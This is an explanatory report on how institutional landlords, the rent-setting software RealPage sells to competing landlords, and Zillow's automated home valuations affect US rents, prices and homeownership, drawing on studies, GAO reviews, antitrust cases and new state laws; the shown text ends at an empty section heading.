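Gurun and colleagues found that neighbourhoods where both merging landlords owned houses also became safer. Reported crimes fell by 5.2% in the year after a merger, with burglaries down 3.0% and thefts down 4.6%. A landlord with 30 houses on a street gets much more of the benefit from paying for better security than a landlord with one. They also found more hiring of security guards and, in satellite images, more light at night. Fewer residents moved away, which can also make a neighbourhood safer. Evictions rose by 4.4% relative to the average, so some of the improvement in safety may have come from evicting tenants.

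Stephen Billings and Adam Soliman found the opposite in Charlotte, where crime rose after investors turned houses into rentals, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *How institutional investors are reshaping American neighborhoods* (2025). Both results could be right, because the mergers put existing rentals under fewer landlords, while the Charlotte purchases replaced owners with tenants. Billings and Soliman's own summary, LSE's *Corporate landlords are eroding the American dream of homeownership* (2023), also reports a 1% fall in registered voters and argues that the conversions eroded home equity in Black neighbourhoods. If that is right, company purchases can raise prices across a suburb while lowering the value of neighbouring houses.

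### The GAO's review of 74 studies

GAO screened 202 studies published between 2005 and 2023 and reviewed the 74 that were relevant. It concluded that institutional investors may have contributed to higher home prices and rents after the financial crisis. It could not reach a clear conclusion about the effects on homeownership or tenants.

The most convincing price study in the review, by Ganduri, Xiao and Xiao, used Fannie Mae's bulk sales of foreclosed houses. Buyers had to bid for whole packages, so they could not pick only the houses on promising streets. Prices of homes within a quarter of a mile of these houses rose 1.4% more than those of homes slightly further away, and in highly distressed neighbourhoods the difference was 7%. Some of this increase probably came from filling empty houses, a benefit that would not occur when a company outbids a family for a well-kept home today.

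Other studies found larger effects but counted many more buyers. Lambie-Hanson, Li and Slonkosky estimated that institutional buyers explained more than half of the recovery in the growth of real house prices between 2006 and 2014. They counted a buyer as institutional if its name included a term such as "corporation" or "limited liability company", even if it owned only one house. The 20 largest buyers had a bigger effect per purchase but made less than 1.5% of purchases, so most of the total effect came from smaller companies. Garriga, Gete and Tsouderou found that investors raised prices most among the cheapest houses and that the effect faded after a few years. The effect was about the same in cities where private equity firms bought heavily as in cities with mostly small investors.

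GAO cited the merger study and a few others that found little or no link to rents. The effect on homeownership was harder to assess because the companies bought foreclosed houses in the same years that foreclosures were reducing the number of owners. Several studies found that homeownership fell more where investors bought, but most could not separate the effect of the purchases from that of the foreclosures.

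Evidence on evictions was the weakest. Some studies found that large owners were more likely to file for eviction, but a filing does not always lead to an eviction, and court records miss tenants whose landlord changes the locks without going to court. Most studies of fees and repairs covered one city or a few companies, and few compared those companies with small landlords, who might do the same things. Because there is no agreed definition of an institutional investor, GAO could attribute few of the effects specifically to the largest companies. Few studies covered the years after 2017.

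Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, published a proposal in 2023 that described the evidence as "simply too thin" to support critics' claims about prices, rents and evictions. Studies by Coven, by Gorback and colleagues, and by Barbieri and Dobbels have since strengthened the case on prices but add little on evictions. In its March 2026 report on ownership, GAO said its work on the effects on markets and tenants was still under way.

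### Do large landlords crowd out first-time buyers?

The argument that large landlords reduce homeownership is strongest for inexpensive houses. Coven found that the companies' houses were about 8% smaller than owner-occupied homes in the same zip codes, and Wang and Zhai found that the companies bought lower-priced homes. In Coven's model, households earning $25,000 to $50,000 a year lost the most owner-occupied homes. Billings says that many of these suburban starter homes had been an important path to ownership for Black families, and An's research on Atlanta, described earlier, is consistent with this. A family that cannot buy also misses any later rise in the house's value, which goes to the company.

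The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, claims that large investors' purchases have cost families in Georgia about $5 billion in home equity, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta leads country in Wall Street-owned rental homes, new report says* (2026). GAO's review found that large investors held almost 72,000 houses in Atlanta in 2022, so the claim amounts to roughly $69,000 a house. To reach a total that large, the group probably assumed that families would otherwise have owned nearly all of the houses. Coven estimates that families would have owned fewer than a quarter of them, and that small landlords, or nobody, would have owned the rest. The loss would then be closer to $1.2 billion, and sellers who got a higher price gained some of it.

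Defenders of the companies reply that most of the companies' tenants could not have bought a house. Pinto and Peter (2026) argue in *Senate Investor Ban to Cut Supply & Hurt Low-Income Families* that large investors add rental homes, repair run-down houses and serve households that cannot buy. Coven has good evidence for part of this: people who moved into the companies' houses came from neighbourhoods where median incomes were 12% lower and children's maths scores were 6% worse. Chang found that turning suburban houses into rentals brought in more non-White and younger households. Ihlanfeldt and Yang, in a study that GAO reviewed, estimated that about 16 extra single-family rentals raised the Black share of households from 2% to 3% in Florida neighbourhoods where few Black families lived. They counted rentals of every kind, so their estimate is not specific to large landlords.

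The claim that tenants could not have bought a home rests largely on a 2021 analysis by Amherst, itself a large landlord. The analysis found that 85% of Amherst's tenants lacked the income or credit score to get a mortgage. But it covered only the company's own tenants, so it left out families who were outbid and may have bought a worse house, moved further out or rented a flat instead.

Judging by Amherst's figures, price was also not always what kept tenants from buying a home. Amherst estimated that a typical tenant household, earning $60,000 a year, could afford a house worth just under $265,000, well above what the company spent on its average house in Dallas or Memphis in 2019. But more than 60% of its tenants had credit scores below 660, well short of the average for new mortgages. For these families, being refused a mortgage may have been a bigger barrier than being outbid by a company,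 and they would gain little if the companies stopped buying.

A better argument for large landlords is that they repair the houses they buy. Goodman and Golding, in another study from GAO's review, reported that two large landlords spent between $15,000 and $39,000 on repairs to each house, while a typical new owner spends about $6,300 in the first year and usually can't borrow for major work. Some of the houses that companies buy would therefore have attracted few families. This argument does not apply to the newer, standard houses that valuation models price most easily. In Raymond's study, algorithmic investors' purchases mostly displaced purchases by owner-occupiers.

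## Rent-setting software shared by competing landlords

A landlord that owns many houses in one neighbourhood can charge a little more than one with a single house there. Landlords who own one building each could gain similar power if they all used the same program to set rents. Landlords use one such program at thousands of American apartment buildings, and renters, states and federal prosecutors have sued its maker and many of its largest customers.

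Rent-setting software, which the industry calls revenue management software, recommends a rent for each unit and date using data on demand, vacancies and comparable units. RealPage, a Texas company, sells most of it. Its products are YieldStar, AI Revenue Management (YieldStar's successor, launched in 2020) and Lease Rent Options, or LRO, which RealPage bought from a rival in 2017.

### From lease records to a recommended rent

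RealPage has not published its formulas, but its marketing, its public filings and the lawsuits describe the main steps.

Most large landlords use software to collect payments, log repairs and track leases, and that software records the rent each tenant actually pays. Rivals who check a listings site see only the asking rent, not whether new tenants get a free month, how many current tenants are renewing or how many apartments are empty. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* lists occupancy, renewals, discounts, seasonal trends and the rents of other participating landlords among the data that programs like YieldStar collect. Federal prosecutors said that YieldStar and AI Revenue Management drew on nonpublic records from competing landlords, and that LRO needed less of this data.

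The program then forecasts how many apartments will become vacant and how many tenants will want them. Suppose a building will have 20 two-bedroom apartments to let next month at $1,500, and the forecast is 19 tenants. The program also needs the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses when rent rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 3.3, cutting the rent by 1.6%, or $24, should bring in the twentieth tenant. The cut makes sense if that tenant is worth more than the $456 a month the landlord gives up on the other 19 leases. Otherwise the landlord earns more by leaving the apartment empty for a while.

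RealPage says that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents, and that it uses pooled, anonymised rent data to estimate the elasticity of demand. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, point out that outsiders don't know whether this elasticity describes the tenants of one building or the tenants of all RealPage's customers together. Using the elasticity for all customers' tenants would lead to higher rents.

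RealPage's YieldStar software recommends rents each day, which managers can accept or review. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) summarises prosecutors' claims about how RealPage encouraged this. Prosecutors said it pushed customers to turn on automatic acceptance and required managers to give a separate business reason for each floor plan where they rejected a recommendation. They also objected to features that limited how far a recommended rent could fall. RealPage says its customers are free to follow, change or ignore its recommendations. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since landlords would usually take good advice they had paid for.

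Vogell's 2022 ProPublica investigation, *Landlords are using an algorithm to raise your rent*, brought RealPage to public attention. It describes the company's executives at a conference celebrating rent increases of as much as 14.5%. Prosecutors later said that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, according to ProPublica. Neither account shows how much those rents would have risen without the software.

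### Reacting faster or competing less

Software can make a landlord more money just by reacting sooner to changes in demand. When demand falls, a landlord who sets rents by habit keeps them too high and loses tenants, while one with good software cuts rents and keeps the building fuller. When demand recovers, the software raises rents sooner. Some managers also follow an old rule of keeping the building full at almost any rent, and a program could raise their rents without any coordination between landlords.

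Software can also weaken competition by helping landlords raise rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the large apartment buildings in an area raise rents by 1% together, they lose only about 1.3%, because tenants have fewer places to go. Suppose a landlord rents out 100 apartments at $1,500 a month and earns $460 a month on each after costs. If only this landlord raises rents by $30, six or seven tenants leave and the landlord makes slightly less. If every large building raises rents by $30, only two or three leave and the landlord makes about $1,700 more a month.

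Calder-Wang and Kim worked out what each explanation predicts for the buildings that use the software.

| | Faster pricing, in a slump | Faster pricing, in a boom | Coordinated pricing, at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents, compared with similar buildings without the software | Lower | Higher | The same or higher |
| Occupancy, compared with similar buildings without the software | Higher | Lower | Lower |
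| Rents, as more buildings nearby adopt it | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Occupancy, as more buildings nearby adopt it | Falls | Rises | Falls |

Faster pricing and coordination between landlords could both explain higher rents in a boom, so comparing buildings with and without the software in good years can't detect coordination. Slumps are better for detecting faster pricing. Comparing neighbourhoods where few buildings use the software with neighbourhoods where many do is more useful for detecting coordination.

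### Rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019

No public register shows which buildings use the software, so Calder-Wang and Kim compiled a list from surveys at an industry conference, software companies' announcements and managers' social media pages. They then matched it to yearly rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019 their data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. No building in the data had the software in 2005. Buildings that used it held 25% of the apartments by 2011 and 34% by 2019, and all of the 20 largest management companies had adopted it.

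These buildings tend to be newer and more luxurious than others, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared each building with others in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of the local rent range, adjusting for age and amenities.

| Year | Rent, compared with similar buildings without the software | Occupancy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 higher |
| 2012 | 0.7% higher | 0.5 lower |
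| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 lower |

In the depths of the recession, tenants in buildings with the software paid less, which is good evidence that the software reacts faster. The evidence that it also kept those buildings fuller is weaker than Calder-Wang and Kim suggest. The 0.4-point gain in occupancy in 2009 is within the margin of error. When they used a management company's adoption in other cities to predict which buildings would have the software, they estimated that rents in 2009 were about 16% lower. Estimated occupancy was slightly lower too, though that difference was also within the margin of error.

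They also found that where a neighbourhood's share of apartments on YieldStar was 10 percentage points higher, buildings that used YieldStar charged about 0.4% more and had occupancy about 0.4 points lower. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. We would expect this pattern if users of the same program were competing less. If the software had simply spread fastest in popular neighbourhoods, occupancy there should have been higher. The spread of one program made no clear difference to rents in buildings that used the other.

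These results come from census tracts, small areas of a few thousand people. Across zip codes, the link with rents was weaker, and for YieldStar it was no longer statistically significant. Unobserved landlord costs could also produce the pattern if they rose fastest where the software spread. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore built a more formal test.

### A test for coordination

The test compares two explanations of rents, competition and coordination, by how believable their implied costs are. If an apartment rents for $1,500 and the building competes with every other building, the elasticity of demand implies a margin of about $460, so the cost of letting the apartment must be about $1,040. If the landlord coordinates with others on the same program, the margin should be larger, perhaps $500, which implies a cost of $1,000. Nobody outside the company knows the real cost, but it shouldn't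 depend on how many similar buildings are nearby, whereas the margin should. The better explanation is the one whose implied costs are less related to factors like this.

Calder-Wang and Kim ran the test on ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. From 2009 to 2017, rents among YieldStar users fitted coordination within that group significantly better than competition, and the same was true of LRO users. They found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. After RealPage bought LRO, the rents of all its customers in 2018 and 2019 fitted partial coordination better than competition, but full coordination did not do significantly better.

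A test like this can rank two explanations but can't prove either. It also assumes that landlords set each year's rents without considering other years, although a landlord who leases an apartment today can't lease it at a higher price next month. Calder-Wang and Kim say that they don't detect any act of coordination and can't judge whether anything illegal happened.

Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways in which coordinated rents could arise, some of them unplanned. For example, rents and demand both rise in summer. A program that doesn't correct for the season would see full buildings at high rents and underestimate how many tenants a higher rent drives away. It would then recommend rents that are too high for a building acting alone. RealPage could also have deliberately designed the program to raise landlords' joint profit. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that a software company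 should prefer to recommend competitive rents, because landlords who lose tenants through bad advice would stop paying for the software. Calder-Wang and Kim respond that customers might stay longer if coordinated rents make the software look valuable.

Another possibility is that landlords who know more about the market set different rents without colluding. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) outline a method for separating rents that better information could explain from rents that landlords could sustain only by punishing each other for undercutting.

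### How much extra rent tenants paid

If users of the same program did coordinate, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that this raised the rent of each apartment by an average of $24.90 a month in 2019, or about 1.4%. Across the 4.2 million apartments where landlords used the software, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion, but its own figures don't multiply to that.) If all RealPage's customers had coordinated fully after the purchase of LRO, the increase would be $53 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim lead with the $53 estimate in slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, but the $25 estimate is safer because their own test did not clearly support full coordination after the purchase.

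Rough arithmetic gives a similar number. In the model, about 79% of the tenants who leave one of these buildings move to housing outside the data, mostly smaller or cheaper rentals, and 21% move to another building in the data. If a quarter of the buildings in the data use the same program, only about 5% of the tenants a landlord loses move to a building that also uses it. The landlords as a group would gain by raising rents by roughly 5% of the $550 they clear on each apartment, or about $28.

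In December 2024, the Council of Economic Advisers published a much larger estimate, that coordination cost tenants in buildings with RealPage's software $70 a month in 2023, or 4% of their rent, and $3.8 billion in total. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024). The more serious problem is that the council did not test for coordination. Citing an earlier draft by Calder-Wang and Kim, it assumed that landlords who used the same program coordinated fully, and calculated what that would cost tenants.

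The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives the method. For each metropolitan area, the council needed the elasticity for all users of one program as a group:

group elasticity = building's elasticity − (share of apartments on the program × difference between the building's and the whole market's elasticity)

rent = cost × elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

The council took its elasticities from the draft, 4.79 for a building and 1.93 for the whole market. If a quarter of a city's apartments use the program, the group's elasticity is about 4.08. A rent of $1,750 then implies a cost of about $1,321. Landlords with that cost would charge $1,669 if they competed, which is $81 a month less. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised the two elasticities to 3.26 and 1.30, which would raise the difference to about $137.

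The council's method gives a figure more than five times as large as Calder-Wang and Kim get from the same elasticities, probably because its formula assumes that the group's elasticity falls in a straight line as more buildings join. In the full model, which tracks where tenants would move, most of them leave the group. Both estimates leave out tenants in buildings without the software, whose landlords can also charge more when their rivals do, so both may miss part of the total cost.

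Managerial Econ (2026), an economics blog, summarises a theoretical model by Luke Froeb, Steven Tschantz and Daniel Sokol that points to an even smaller effect. A nearly full apartment building can't take in many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so nearly full buildings barely compete and have little to gain from coordinating. In the model, landlords who share occupancy data compete harder, because each can respond to the actual state of the market instead of an average. An article on PYMNTS, a business news site, uses the model to explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's figure is small. The model describes what could happen in a market with fixed capacity, and does not contradict the neighbourhood evidence, in which buildings were emptier where more of them shared a program.

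In a smaller project at the UC Berkeley School of Information, use of RealPage predicted higher rents in some models, but one direct comparison showed no significant difference. The results did not show whether coordination caused the higher rents.

### Rents in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods

In *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration*, Ranade (2026) used stock-market filings to locate the buildings of five listed property companies (AvalonBay, Equity Residential, Essex, Mid-America Apartment Communities and UDR) and calculated their share of rentals in 665 census tracts in ten metropolitan areas. Where that share was twice as high, rents grew by 2.8 percentage points more between 2019 and 2023. Among tracts in the same metropolitan area where the companies had a high share of rentals, rents grew 5.9 points more in those where most residents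 were not White.

Ranade measured who owns the buildings but not whether the buildings used the software. All five companies are on Calder-Wang and Kim's list of early users, so their buildings probably used it. But the study leaves out every other landlord that used the same program, including Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the country. It would treat a neighbourhood full of Greystar buildings as unaffected by the software.

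The evidence is also statistically weak. The 2.8-point result has a p-value of 0.086 under the more cautious of two methods, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 9% of the time. The rent index covers zip codes, so neighbouring tracts often share one figure. Rents changed a lot between 2019 and 2023 as people moved during the pandemic, and these companies may have owned buildings in places that became popular for other reasons. Ranade also writes that the Justice Department's 2024 complaint named the five companies, but it named only RealPage, and none of the five was among the six landlords the department added in January 2025. A racial difference is plausible, since tenants with fewer alternatives are easier to overcharge, but this study is weak evidence that the software caused one.

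### The renters' case

Three days after ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022, a group of renters sued RealPage and several landlords. Dozens more lawsuits followed, and a court combined the cases in Nashville. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Landlords who each decide independently to raise rents don't break antitrust law, even if they all do it, so the renters had to show an agreement. They argued that each landlord gave RealPage its private records knowing that its rivals were doing the same, and that RealPage used the combined records to set rents for all of them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier without speaking to each other.

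Much also depended on which legal standard the court would apply to such an agreement. Courts treat ordinary price fixing as illegal per se, so plaintiffs don't have to prove that it raised prices. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason, under which plaintiffs must define a market and show harm there, and defendants can respond with benefits such as fewer empty apartments. Faster pricing in a slump would therefore help RealPage's defence only under the rule of reason.

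Judges have disagreed about whether to treat rent-setting software as ordinary price fixing. In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Nashville let the apartment renters' case against RealPage proceed, but under the rule of reason, because the alleged scheme was too unlike ordinary price fixing. In 2024, federal agencies told the courts that the ban on price fixing applies even when a program only recommends the price. That December, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle held that the per se rule applied to similar claims against Yardi, a smaller competitor.

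In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a related claim in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same pricing software. The court held that competitors do not restrain trade merely by each buying a licence for the same program. The hotel guests who sued had not based their appeal on a conspiracy among the hotels, and the software did not pool the hotels' confidential data. The ruling protects landlords who only use the same product, but has much less bearing on landlords who feed it private records.

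Most of the landlords settled before any court could decide the main question. In October 2025, Greystar and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, and to stop giving RealPage nonpublic data, according to Fortune's *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers* (2025). More companies joined, and the court approved settlements of nearly $360 million, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, citing a filing of 15 October 2026.

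The settlement fund totals $359,925,000, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website. Anyone who rented an apartment between October 2018 and November 2025 in a building licensed for RealPage's software can file a claim until 29 January 2027. The companies deny wrongdoing, and according to the website, the court has not decided who is right. The website lists landlords and managers as settling defendants, but not RealPage.

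The fund comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments, before lawyers' fees. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate an overcharge of $25 a month, so the fund covers about three and a half months of overcharges from a period of more than seven years. If their estimate is right, the landlords paid back about 4% of the total, which is a small penalty for a landlord deciding whether to use such software.

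### The Justice Department's case

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, accusing it of reducing competition among landlords and monopolising the market for rent-setting software. In January 2025 the department added six large landlords, including Greystar. Greystar settled that August and RealPage in November. Under its settlement, RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to the Associated Press' *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025). RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies, and more procompetitive effects".

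Under the settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data when its program calculates a rent. It can still train its models on such data if the leases are at least a year old. It must remove the features that limit rent cuts, and it may not discuss nonpublic data at its customers' meetings. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* adds that RealPage can't use pricing models for areas smaller than a state and has to end its rent surveys. A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for at least four years. RealPage said that many of the changes match what it already does, which suggests the settlement may not change rents much.

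In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department to explain how these settlement terms significantly limit the sharing of sensitive data. One reason to ask is that rents may be too high because the program underestimates how easily tenants leave a particular building, a possible cause listed by Calder-Wang and Kim. A model trained on a whole state's old leases could make the same mistake. The settlement stops landlords from tracking each other's current rents through RealPage, but it does not require the program to use each building's own elasticity of demand.

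Other defendants have settled separately. Blackstone's LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The property manager Willow Bridge settled with the Department of Justice (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*). The District of Columbia obtained $9.3 million from two landlords in its own case (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

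Lawyers have drawn lessons for other industries from this case and from a Justice Department settlement with Agri Stats, which collects data from meat producers. The Reuters commentary *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* (2026) concludes that the risk depends on what information competitors share and how they use it. WilmerHale's *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (2026) points to data and pricing tools that only some participants in a market can get. Tenants negotiating renewals knew only the asking rents and lacked the data on actual rents across the city that landlords had pooled.

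### State and city laws

Because existing law requires proof of an agreement, several governments have banned certain kinds of rent-setting software outright. In 2024, San Francisco became the first city to ban the sale and use of programs that set rents with competitors' nonpublic data. Philadelphia passed a similar law that year, and Minneapolis, Jersey City and Berkeley followed in 2025.

In October 2025, New York became the first state with a ban. Its law is broader because it covers programs that combine rents or lease terms from two or more landlords to recommend a rent, even if all the data are public. California instead changed its antitrust law, which since January 2026 has expressly covered agreements to use a shared pricing algorithm, in any industry, and has made such cases easier to bring. Colorado's legislature passed a ban on rent-setting software in 2025, but the governor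 vetoed it.

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025 and New York that November, arguing that rent recommendations are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The argument looks stronger against New York, since a state usually needs a better reason to stop a company from analysing public information than to stop competitors from sharing confidential information.

McQuade (2025), a law review article, argues that new laws should target only the features that make a scheme harmful. In a slump like that of 2009, a law that bans shared nonpublic data would still let a landlord forecast demand from its own leases and cut rents early, while a law that also bans recommendations based on public data could leave tenants with slower cuts. In its proposals for Chicago, the Roosevelt Institute also favours banning nonpublic competitor data.

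### From higher rents to higher bids

Higher rents let a landlord bid more for a property. If software adds $50 a month to the rent and costs stay the same, income rises by $600 a year. A landlord who requires a 6% yield can then bid $600 ÷ 0.06 = $10,000 more.

| Source of the extra rent | Extra rent a month | Added to the highest bid at a 6% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, 2019 | $25 | $5,000 |
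| Example | $50 | $10,000 |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, if all RealPage customers coordinated fully | $53 | $10,600 |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | $14,000 |

These figures overstate a real landlord's gain, because the extra rent comes with more empty apartments. In 2015, buildings with the software charged 2.7% more but had occupancy 0.7 points lower, so they collected only about 2% more rent, before paying for the software. A careful buyer would discount the gain further, because anyone who paid $10,000 extra for a property because of coordinated rents would lose most of that money if a court or a new law ended the coordination.

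Landlords who never bought the software also gain. When buildings that use it raise their rents, some tenants move to buildings that don't use it, and the owners of those buildings can charge a little more and stay full. Owners of all sizes could then bid more for rental property. If coordinated rents affect ownership at all, they should move some homes from households to landlords in general, without favouring large landlords over small ones.

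No study has tested whether landlords who adopted the software went on to buy more property. Calder-Wang and Kim can't track company growth because their data show only who managed each building in 2019. Large managers adopted the software early, but they were already large when they did. Greystar managed about 950,000 apartments in 2025, mostly for other owners, so managing more apartments would not mean that it owned more.

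The data show that landlords could use the same software on a large scale while ownership stayed very spread out. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's percentage share. A hundred companies with 1% each score 100, a monopoly scores 10,000, and the Justice Department calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In the ten cities that Calder-Wang and Kim tested, the index for ownership of large apartment buildings was below 80 everywhere, while the index for software ranged from 149 in Minneapolis to 2,796 in Seattle. If landlords can get some of the benefits of a merger by subscribing to the same program, they have less reason to buy each other's buildings.

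A landlord with more apartments can predict its vacancies more accurately, much as an insurer with more customers can predict its claims. In the model by Froeb and colleagues, this leads to fuller buildings and lower rents. That would make large owners more profitable even if they shared nothing with competitors.

### From apartments to houses

The findings for apartments probably overstate the effect of shared software on house rents. The renters' settlement covers only apartments, and so do the estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim and by the Council of Economic Advisers. A building with 200 similar apartments gives the software a steady supply of data from new leases. Scattered houses differ more, and each one comes up for rent perhaps once every year or two.

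Coordination is also profitable only if its users control a large share of the homes tenants could choose from. About a third of the apartments in Calder-Wang and Kim's data were in buildings that used the software. Even in Jacksonville, the largest companies together hold only 22% of rented houses. In some zip codes around Atlanta, though, large landlords own about 70% of rented houses. If those few companies all set rents with the same program, tenants there would have little chance of avoiding it.

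Mergers between house landlords give a rough ceiling for the effect of shared rent-setting software, because a merged company controls all the rents in both portfolios, while landlords who share a program can still ignore it. Where both companies owned houses, the mergers that Gurun and colleagues studied added only about $10 a month to a $2,000 rent, which would raise a bid for a house by about $2,000. The ceiling would be higher if many landlords used the same program, since each of these mergers combined only two companies.

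Large owners of houses may not need the shared software. A company with 80,000 houses can use its own leases to estimate how tenants respond to rents, while a landlord with 12 houses has far too few leases to do so. If new laws stop landlords from pooling their data, the largest companies would lose little, but small landlords would lose a pricing method they can't build themselves.

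## Whether AI tools help individual buyers and sellers keep up

A family looking for a house has even less data than a landlord who owns 12. But it can look up a free estimate of almost any house's value and ask an AI assistant to explain a mortgage or draft an offer. In experiments, AI agents (systems that search, negotiate or transact on someone's behalf) have also bargained over prices without human help.

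### Free price estimates

Zillow's free estimates, called Zestimates, cover about 104 million American homes. When *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) examined them, Zillow was reporting a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Owners who haven't yet chosen an asking price for the model to use get the less accurate kind of estimate. For a $300,000 house, half of those estimates would be off by more than $20,000. That still seems no worse than guessing. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) cites three studies from before such estimates existed, which found errors of 5%, 14% and 16% in people's valuations of homes.

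To see whether people act on the Zestimate, Zillow's estimate of a home's value, Fu and colleagues used three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019. Each change suddenly moved the estimates of most houses while the houses stayed the same, so a matching jump in asking prices was probably a response to the new estimate. In Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a 1% higher estimate led owners to ask 0.73% more, or about $2,200 on a $300,000 house. Among houses with the same asking price, it raised the sale price by only 0.08%, or about $240.

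The second effect is uncertain. Fu, Jin and Liu's *Human-Algorithm Interactions* (2022), an earlier draft that used a different method, put it at 0.26%. Malik and Manzoor, who did not hold the asking price fixed, found that an extra $10,000 on the Zestimate adds about $1,500 to the sale price. Yu's *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source* (2020), which used 120,482 sales around Philadelphia, also found that sale prices respond to the Zestimate. Yu suggests that a public estimate helps a buyer and a seller agree when their own information points to different prices, and that it may reduce racial gaps in prices because it is less biased than the information people would otherwise use.

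### Who gains from the Zestimate

In *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, Runshan Fu, Yan Huang and three colleagues estimated how much buyers and sellers gain from the Zestimate, Zillow's automated estimate of a home's value. They built a model of the market from 4,027 homes in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods and compared sales with and without the Zestimate. On average, it raised sellers' profit by 4.36% and buyers' surplus, the difference between what a house is worth to its buyer and the price, by 5.94%.

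An estimate of a house's value can benefit both buyer and seller by changing who buys it. An owner who has little idea what a house is worth may take the first reasonable offer. With an estimate, the owner can set a higher minimum and wait, so the house more often goes to someone who particularly wants it.

Zillow's estimates are less accurate in poorer neighbourhoods, but people there gained more from them because they had been less sure of prices. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, puts the gain in sellers' profit at 4.78% in poorer neighbourhoods and 4.21% in richer ones, and the gain for buyers at 9.09% and 7.26%. The overall figure of 5.94% is lower than both buyer figures, so the release must be mixing two measures, but the study's own abstract also reports larger gains in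 poorer neighbourhoods.

The Zestimate leaves some owners worse off. Only 44% of sellers whose houses it undervalued still came out ahead. NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* explains that an estimate that is too low can reduce the sale price, while one that is too high can keep a house on the market longer.

The Zestimate probably helps homeowners more than home buyers when they deal with investors. When every owner can look up an estimate, investors' programs find fewer underpriced houses. A family trying to outbid an investor gets much less from the Zestimate, because the investor already has an estimate at least as good.

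### Whether errors feed back into prices

Zillow updates its model with recent sales. If owners set their prices by the Zestimate, those sale prices partly reflect the model's earlier estimates. The model then looks more accurate than it is, so Zillow shows a narrower range around each estimate and owners trust the estimates more. In Malik and Manzoor's theory, this can continue until sale prices match the Zestimate exactly and neither depends on what people would otherwise have paid.

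They point out one sign of such overconfidence: when Zillow overhauled its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, yet the average range that Zillow displayed widened from 22.7% to 24.7% of the estimate. The earlier ranges may have been too narrow, although Zillow could have had other reasons to widen them.

Malik and Manzoor's own measurements suggest that the feedback loop between Zestimates and sale prices is weak. When a house sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes each rise by about $2,000. An error of $10,000 in one estimate would therefore add about $1,500 to that house's sale price, then $300 to the estimates of the similar homes, then $45 to the price of any that sold. Malik and Manzoor accept that single errors fade like this, but they worry that people will come to rely on the estimates much more than they do now, which could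 happen if AI assistants quote the Zestimate as the value of a house.

Fu and colleagues ran a similar calculation and then checked it against real events. The start of the pandemic in March 2020 temporarily pushed prices up in some zip codes and down in others. The gaps between those places closed within a few months, whereas they should have lasted if the feedback loop made errors persist. The evidence covers only three cities, but all of it supports the conclusion that errors fade.

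### What buyers and sellers use AI for

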